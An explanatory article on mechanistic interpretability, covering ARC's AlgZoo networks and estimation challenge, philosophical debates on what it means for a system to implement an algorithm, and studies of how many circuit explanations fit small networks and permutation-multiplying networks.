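An empty explanation gets no credit under this measure, because it leaves all of the network's performance surprising. The measure also penalises brute force, because someone who checks a million cases separately and finds the right answer in each has relied on a million facts, and each adds to the total.

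### The smaller of two numbers

AlgZoo is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the smallest case the sequence has only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the network has to pick the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons, which it updates after reading each number. After a rescaling that doesn't change its answers, its calculation is:

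```
After x₀:   u  = ReLU(x₀)               v  = ReLU(−x₀)
After x₁:   u′ = ReLU(x₁ − p·u + q·v)   v′ = ReLU(−x₁ + r·u − s·v)
Decision:   Δ  = β·v′ − α·u′
```

The network picks x₁ if Δ is positive and x₀ if it is negative. Training made α and β positive, p and s at most 1, and q and r at least 1.

If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, u′ would be the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀, and v′ the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁. With the inputs 3 and 5, u′ is 2 and v′ is 0, so Δ is negative and the network correctly picks 3. ARC built this always-correct version by hand.

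The trained network is less tidy. If we plot x₀ against x₁, its calculation divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges only one of u′ and v′ is active, and the answer is always right. For example, if x₀ is positive and x₁ is less than p·x₀, only v′ is active and Δ = β(r·x₀ − x₁). This is positive, as it should be, because x₁ is smaller than x₀ and r is at least 1.

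Errors occur only in the other two wedges, which surround the line x₀ = x₁. Both neurons are active there, and for positive inputs

Δ = (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁

The answer is always right only if the two coefficients are equal. In the trained network they match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that falls between the boundary and the line:

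(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The estimate is very close to the measured error rate. Computing it took a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The explanation relies on about 40 bits of surprise:

- 10 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters.
- 4 bits for whether each of p, q, r and s is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron.
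- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains about the error rate itself. The count of 40 bits is approximate, though. The third item follows from the second, because in the example above a₀ is βr and a₁ is β, so knowing that r is at least 1 is enough to determine which is larger. Without the third item, the count is about 36 bits. ARC also did not measure the bits of optimisation. It says only that 40 plausibly matches them, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" saying that it fully understands this network.

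### From 10 parameters to 432

Checking every wedge works only because there are six of them. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, and the surprise from checking them soon exceeds the number of bits needed to store the weights.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each piece separately. Their estimate roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than in the two-number case. They also used the analysis to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

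They did not manage the same for a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did identify what several of its neurons compute. Two of them, labelled 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

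If the old sum n₂ + n₄ is the largest number so far, the new sum is the larger of that number and x. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, the sum goes from 12 to 50 and stays there.

Other neurons use these two to compute the largest number when one position is left out. In the same sequence, leaving out 50 gives 30, and leaving out any other number gives 50. These values show where the largest number is and what the second-largest is. ARC's researchers used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

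But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. It has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. They found a clear role for only five of the trained neurons, and most of the others have many more connections. They also did not work out the combined effect of the approximations in their account.

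The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on 1%, so on at least 3.7% of sequences the trained network fails and the hand-built one succeeds. A program that performs better than the network it is meant to explain has left out the reasons for such mistakes. As an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, 99% is off by 3.7 percentage points, and about 33 random test runs would typically give an estimate as close.

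ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. To check that a method hasn't succeeded by luck, researchers can add noise to the weights and average the method's error over the altered networks. For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, ARC would consider matching the efficiency of sampling a major breakthrough. AlgZoo's tasks are easy for a large language model, so the difficulty of explaining a network with 432 parameters suggests that researchers are far from fully explaining a language model.

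### Starting from untrained networks

ARC's main published results since AlgZoo concern problems with random, untrained parameters. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this case to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

The method estimates a network's average output without running it. If a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Simple versions of the method compute the means and correlations of each layer's neurons from those of the layer before, assuming that the weighted sums follow bell curves. After the first layer this is only approximately true, so more elaborate versions also track how the sums differ from bell curves. For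 wide networks, Hilton and ARC colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that the method is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

The method breaks down in deep networks, so in 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public competition to improve it. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer within a fixed limit on computation. They could use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

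In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes why the mechanistic methods struggled. Each layer's approximation adds a small error, which later layers neither reduce nor magnify, so the errors build up over all 32 layers. Another participant, trim_qewas, calculated in *The Compendium* (2026) that even perfect knowledge of the means and correlations at every layer would have earned only about fifth place.

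For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to help methods like ARC's. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a contestant in about tenth place in September, describes a mechanistic method that beat sampling by a factor of about 200. The table gives scores in billionths. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum share of 10%, so lower is better. Scores from different phases are not comparable.

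| Phase | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading entry, method unpublished | 1.5 |
| 1 | Perfect means and correlations at every layer (hypothetical) | 55 |
| 1 | Best published entry, using carefully spread test inputs | 144 |
| 1 | Mechanistic entry by Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* | 1,650 |
| 2 | Mechanistic entry by 504aldo | 5.4 |
| 2 | Pure sampling | 1,200 |

These standings are provisional, because AIcrowd decides the prizes by running the final entries on new networks. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners do not appear to have been announced by early December. The contest so far supports ARC's claim for wide, fairly shallow networks but casts doubt on how well its methods handle depth. It provides little evidence about implementation claims, because random networks haven't learned an algorithm.

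### Accuracy as a test of mechanism

The contest also shows that a good score doesn't make a method mechanistic. Part of 504aldo's method assumes that one statistic of each layer is proportional to another, with constants fitted on eight sample networks. This assumption roughly halved the error, but 504aldo doesn't know why the two statistics are proportional. Fitting a pattern on some networks and relying on it in others is close to what Winer's rule forbids. ARC kept a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less weight to methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

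ARC had hoped to replace this kind of judgement with a formal test. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling, by a precise measure of total error. AI systems could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for that advantage. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that deduction can do as well as sampling. They also note that some refined forms of sampling have the same advantage without being mechanistic, so the test would have accepted methods that explain nothing.

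### Estimates that nobody can read

Even a fully mechanistic estimate may not reveal what algorithm a network uses. ARC accepts this and says that human understanding is not its aim. It expects most networks to contain structure too complex for people to follow. In its plan, an explanation is a formal object that an algorithm processes, so no person has to read it, and it may be as large and as hard to read as the network. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.

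This is a good reply if the goal is to control a system's behaviour. Winer describes a plan in which researchers record structure as training adds it, use that record to estimate how often the system would cause a catastrophe, and then train the system to lower the estimate. The plan can work without anyone understanding the explanation, as long as the estimate is reliable.

The reply does not help someone who claims that a network implements a named algorithm. A network's accuracy depends only on its outputs, so an accurate estimate of it supports at most the second of the five meanings of "implements", and only on average. Suppose an estimator correctly deduces from a network's weights that the network almost always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly. The deduction must have followed the network's actual steps in some form, but people can't learn from it whether the network stores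 a + b or b + c if they can't read it.

People can read the deduction for the two-number network, and it describes the network more precisely than the tidy program does. The claim that the network subtracts one number from the other is almost exactly true near the line x₀ = x₁. Elsewhere the network computes an unequally weighted difference, such as r·x₀ − x₁, that matches the true difference only in sign. A researcher who compared only the answers would see the two programs disagree on about one in 13,000 inputs and could easily miss that they calculate different quantities in four of the six wedges.

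## Can the tests single out one algorithm?

Several algorithms can pass the same test, and researchers disagree about whether such a test can establish that a network implements any one of them. Some hold that a network's algorithm is unknown until the alternatives have been ruled out. Others reply that several accounts of one network can be correct at once. Philosophers had a similar argument decades ago about what makes a physical object a computer.

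### A rock that computes

Suppose an object implements a program whenever some mapping matches the object's states to the program's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, so by this definition it implements a program that keeps flipping a bit.

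In 1988 Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a general argument. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, so we can divide any period into intervals and label the object's state in each interval with whatever state the program should be in. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs, he argued that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton. John Searle similarly argued that a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If this is right, saying that a network implements Left adds nothing to saying that it gives Left's answers.

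Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the mapping must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. A rock at temperature T in the evening may not warm to T+1, so it fails this requirement. The object must also reproduce the transitions that the program never makes on a particular run.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is not enough. Imagine a device that keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Every sequence of inputs leaves the device in a different state, so for every possible input we can label the device's state with the one the automaton would have reached. If the device always outputs 0, it would then implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and outputs 0 either way, even though only the labelling distinguishes primes from other numbers.

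Chalmers therefore added the requirement that each variable of the program correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts behave correctly in every combination, including those that never occurred. A device that relies on records can meet this requirement only if every part records the previous state of every other part. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers accepted that this leaves a gap in the definition, though no realistic object could meet the definition this way. The requirement may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move a variable from one place in memory to another.

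Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to counterfactuals, arguing that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. Chalmers had already answered that one such sequence leaves out most of an automaton's structure. For neural networks, at least, researchers can test the counterfactuals directly by overwriting activations.

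### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of evidence leave only one explanation standing. They used networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and followed two strategies:

- **Where, then what:** find a circuit that gives the network's answers by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes.
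- **What, then where:** start with an algorithm, then search for activations that behave like its variables in interchange interventions.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, they tried two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could compute. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

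A smaller, made-up XOR network shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. For input bits p and q,

h₁ = ReLU(p + q)

h₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

and the answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.5. The neuron h₁ is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0 as "on", h₁ computes "p or q". If we count only values above 1 as "on", it computes "p and q". The second reading fails in this network, because h₂ also computes "p and q", and that alone doesn't determine the answer. In a larger network, another neuron could supply the missing information, and both readings would survive.

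As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had just one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match under the second. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But even in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

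These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even though a network can hold two copies of a variable. The 45,543 interpretations also come from a weak test, which checks the network's answers after everything outside a circuit is deleted. Two different formulas achieved perfect interchange accuracy, which is more troubling, and choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out.

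### Alignment maps that do the algorithm's work

The matches in that study linked variables to groups of neurons. With a more flexible alignment map, far more algorithms fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

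1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, the activations determine the input, so they serve the same purpose as Chalmers's record of inputs. The map can recover the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's new answer and set the activations to values that make the network produce it. The third assumption guarantees that such values exist.

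The proof would not apply to a network that runs Right and keeps only a and b + c, because different inputs can leave it in the same state. But transformers rarely lose information this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and trained it to maximise interchange accuracy. On hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the map reached over 80% with an untrained network. They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification, using an algorithm whose one variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared. The map reached 100% on models with random weights,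 which can't identify an indirect object at all, so the ability must have come from the map.

Simpler maps better distinguished trained models from untrained ones. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. But for hierarchical equality, even the complex maps never scored above chance with an algorithm that stores the first object's identity, probably because the maps were too small.

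### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to limit which maps count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) does this by defining implementation relative to a suitable class of maps. It shows why the class matters with a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer. The second pair matches exactly when these two values are equal. A map can therefore turn the circuit into one that compares each pair separately, although no part of the original circuit stores the result for the second pair.

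To make the translated circuit treat the first pair as different, a researcher has to change the first stored value and also rewire the calculation of the second. The circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair if we allow this rewiring, but not if we allow only changes to stored values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that perfect agreement under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

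Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. One justification is that later layers can easily read a value that is a weighted sum of activations. But this is an assumption about networks in general, and some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear map can separate. Using only linear maps could therefore miss a variable that such a network uses. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

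Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

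Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A researcher takes the activation along the diagonal between the two from a sentence about a woman and puts it into a sentence about a man. The difference of 4 in the gender neuron becomes a change of 2 in each coordinate, so the verb value moves from −1 to 1 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

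Comparing ordinary outputs would show that this claim is false, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". That check fails when a false account also gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious variables in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The verb example resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but the model uses the verb direction all the time, so a check for dormant directions would not be enough.

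### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to judge a map by how well it works on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the 2025 indirect-object experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others. Interchange accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how the model represents their order.

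The same kind of map did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would not have revealed the problem. A researcher has to choose new inputs on which a memorised map would fail but a real variable would still work.

Even then, success doesn't rule out every false match. The gender neuron in the imagined model responds to every masculine or feminine subject, so swaps along the diagonal would work even for subjects the researcher had never tried. Testing on new inputs is good at detecting a map that has memorised its training data, but it may not detect one that connects two real directions the network itself never connects.

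### Accepting more than one description

It is not always a problem if more than one algorithm fits a network. Chalmers points out that a computer can run several programs at once, and that one program can run inside another. Most objects implement more than one automaton, and the idea of implementation would be empty only if every object implemented every automaton. Descriptions can also differ in detail. If a network adds three numbers by adding a and b first, then the less detailed description, that it adds three numbers, is also true.

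Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed view, that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling the network. They compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The comparison works only when the rival explanations make the same predictions. Left and Right predict different answers when someone overwrites their stored values, so usefulness on ordinary inputs is no reason to accept both.

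Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a more precise way to decide when two explanations are the same. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This suggests a way to compare two networks without naming either one's algorithm:

1. For each network, find the parts that do not affect the task, and alter them to create variants that should run the same algorithm.
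2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network.

If the two networks run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Networks made from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73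 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model.

The method can show that two networks probably share an algorithm, but not which algorithm it is. The researcher must still choose a class of maps. Sun and Toneva note that if every map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm, so all explanations become equivalent. To make the variants, the researcher must also already know which parts of each network are irrelevant, and which parts count as irrelevant depends on the ablation method.

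### Different circuits that do the same thing

Two circuits with few connections in common may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should answer D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

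Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rarer tokens were larger. But connections found only for rare tokens helped across all the bands, whereas they should have helped mainly with rare tokens if the model used a different method for them. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Even repeated searches within one band found different circuits that did the same thing.

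A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the analysis used on the Pythia models detected the difference. In the Pythia models, that analysis could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points on a circuit's own band. It also did not examine separate token positions or features inside a component.

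Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Testing this way raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. When the researchers kept only the selected connections, they found that the circuits differed but that the differences had little effect.

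These results suggest that many of the 85 circuits in the first XOR network may also be different samples of one mechanism. They don't prove it, because two circuits that give the same answers can still pass different intermediate values. Finding out requires a test for which the explanations predict different results.

### An experiment that separates two accounts

Two accounts conflict if there is some permitted experiment for which they predict different results. The small XOR network provides an example. Suppose everyone agrees that h₁ stores "p or q" and h₂ stores "p and q", but two researchers disagree about the last step:

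- **Account A:** answer "yes" if "p or q" is true and "p and q" is false.
- **Account B:** answer "yes" if the two stored values differ.

The accounts agree on all four inputs and on every intermediate value. Ablating either neuron to zero may not distinguish them. With the input 1, 1, for example, setting h₂ to zero makes both accounts predict "yes". But a researcher can run the network on 0, 0 and import h₂ from a run on 1, 1. This makes "p or q" false and "p and q" true, so Account A predicts "no" and Account B predicts "yes". The network's output is 0 − 2 = −2, so its answer is "no" and Account B is wrong.

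One could also say that h₁ stores the number of 1s in the input, since its values are 0, 1 and 2. This is compatible with Account A, because the number of 1s determines whether "p or q" is true, and both descriptions predict the same yes-or-no answer after every swap. The count also predicts the exact output, so it describes the same step in more detail.

Account B can still be defended, because no ordinary input makes "p and q" true while "p or q" is false. The experiment therefore puts the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. A researcher who cares only about the four ordinary inputs could treat the two accounts as equivalent. On Chalmers's view they differ, because an implementation must also hold for combinations that never occur. Neither position is mistaken, but they answer different questions, so an implementation claim should state which inputs and interventions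 it covers.

In a larger network, a fair test between two accounts could go as follows:

1. Fix an alignment map for each account, from the same restricted class, before looking at the deciding results.
2. Run the two algorithms on many combinations of base and source inputs to find swaps for which their predictions differ. This is cheap because it doesn't require running the network.
3. Make those swaps in the network, using inputs that played no part in fitting the maps. Include swaps of several variables at once.
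4. Repeat the fitting and testing on an untrained copy of the network. If an account scores as well there, its success comes from the map.

The result may support one account or contradict both. If a network averages the answers of Left and Right, neither program predicts what happens after a swap. If the accounts place the same variable in different sets of activations, the researcher can swap each set separately and then both together. When each separate swap has half the predicted effect and the joint swap has the full effect, the network holds two copies of the variable, and only the claim that one set produces the whole effect is false.

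Such an experiment can compare only accounts that someone has written down. There is no complete list of candidate algorithms for a large network, so a successful test shows that an account did better than the named rivals, but other accounts might also pass. The result is stronger evidence if the rivals were serious ones. Researchers have proposed serious rival accounts for networks that multiply elements of a group.

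## Do the tests reject false claims? Networks whose algorithm is disputed or known

A test supports a claim only if false claims tend to fail it. Suppose true claims pass a test 90% of the time. If false claims pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8). If they pass 5% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 18. Researchers who propose an algorithm usually report that it passed their tests, but readers also need to know how often a false proposal would have passed.

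To check whether the tests reject false claims, researchers need claims that are known to be false, or at least seriously disputed. Some come from networks for which researchers have proposed conflicting algorithms, and others from networks that researchers have built to run an algorithm they chose.

### Multiplying permutations

The best-documented dispute concerns permutations of five objects. A permutation is one of the 120 ways to rearrange the objects among places 1 to 5. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out the first and then the second, and the result is also one of the 120. The order can change the result. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the object in place 1 to place 3, but the opposite order moves it to place 2.

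Mathematicians call a set with an operation like this a group if, for every element, the set contains one that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113.

The networks in the dispute take two permutations, x and y, and output a logit for each of the 120 possible products. The product xy means applying y first, then x. The networks have one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies a ReLU to the sum. The trained networks give the correct product for almost all of the 14,400 possible input pairs, so the dispute is entirely about how they compute it.

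### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix, such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. The sign representation of the permutations is just a number, 1 or −1, depending on whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Writing M(x) for the matrix of x, the claimed algorithm has three steps:

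1. Look up M(x) and M(y).
2. Multiply them to get M(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, multiply M(xy) by the matrix of the permutation that undoes z, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is called the trace.

In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus 1. If z is the right answer, undoing it returns all five objects to their places, so the trace is 4. If z is wrong, undoing it returns at most three objects to their places, so the trace is at most 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed for addition modulo 113 is a special case.

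The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The component matching the standard representation's M(xy) accounted for only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons' activations, but removing it raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. The researchers found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups and concluded that all these networks used the algorithm.

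*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. Its account relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup. This subgroup divides all 120 permutations into five equal sets, called cosets, according to where they move that object.

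Consider a neuron that checks whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Let m be the place to which y moves this object, and let k be the place from which x moves an object to place 1. The product moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when k = m. The neuron gives the five places the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes

ReLU[v(k) − v(m)]

If k = m, the result is 0. If k is 2 and m is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. When this neuron is active, the product certainly doesn't move the object from 5 to 1, and the network can favour the other answers. The neuron misses cases where the difference is negative, so the network needs more neurons to cover them. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place are together enough to identify the product.

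Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99% of the neurons responded to the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, removing the neurons that did not respond to cosets left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers also altered the networks in ways meant to break or preserve a coset mechanism, and the results matched their predictions.

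They found that most of the evidence that the network uses matrices is equally consistent with it using cosets. A network that uses cosets in effect counts how many objects xy and z move to the same place, and this count equals the trace plus 1. The two algorithms therefore predict the same pattern of logits, so the 84.8% figure isn't evidence for one over the other.

A better test is one on which the accounts differ. Stander and colleagues compared the output weights of different neurons. The average correlation was 81.4% between neurons that responded to the same coset and −0.2% between neurons linked only by belonging to closely related subgroups. Neurons of the second kind often belong to the same representation, so the matrix account does not explain the difference.

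### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues then found that both papers were right about individual neurons, since every network they examined had the properties each paper reported. But neither paper explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices, and the coset account did not specify which values the neurons should give to the five places.

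According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit for the standard representation contains a neuron for each of the 25 combinations, and all of these neurons use the same five values. Leaving out a constant, the logit for a possible answer z is then

−(sum over the five starting places of ReLU[v(k) − v(m)])

For each starting place, m is again the place to which y moves the object, and k is the place from which x would move it to where z puts it. If z is the right answer, k = m every time and the sum is 0. If z is wrong, the five values of k are the same places as the values of m, in a different order. The differences v(k) − v(m) then add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer gets a lower logit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the logit of every wrong answer is at least 2 below that of the right answer.

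This argument fails if different neurons use different values or if some of the combinations are missing. The account therefore makes falsifiable claims about the weights.

It also explained a puzzling result from the first paper. The permutations of five objects have two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often. A circuit for the standard representation needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, while one for the other needs at least 10² = 100.

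### A comparison over 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. They turned both the coset account and their own account into verifiers, which use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy.

| Method | Networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
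| Coset account | All 100 | 0% | not reported |
| New account | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New account | The 55% that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The new account gave a guarantee close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that in many of the failed networks, the neurons did not share values or some combinations were missing. Networks without shared values tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, perhaps because training had reached a worse solution.

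The 91.7% figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers looked for exceptions among the networks whose guarantees had failed. Still, their test rejected their own explanation for 45% of the networks, and they could identify the reasons in the weights. Every network had passed the earlier measurements of representations and cosets.

The 0% for cosets is harder to interpret. The coset account leaves many details of the weights open, and the verifier had to assume the worst about them, so the allowance for error was larger than the right answer's lead. The account also doesn't specify the constants that the networks add to their logits. To make the test fairer, Wu and colleagues also trained networks without these constants, but the guarantee was still 0%.

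They still treat the 0% as weak evidence against the coset account, because some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The result shows only that the account was too incomplete to support this proof. The networks may still use cosets, and the new account implies that their neurons respond to them.

### Interventions that a false claim survives

Wu and colleagues also tested the coset paper's interventions on networks they trained to add modulo 53, where the coset account must be false. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so there are no useful cosets. If the interventions were good evidence for cosets, the results should have been different in this case.

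| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
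| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both cases. The noise did more damage to the networks that add, but Wu and colleagues had trained these for less time, and the networks' loss was already higher before the noise was added.

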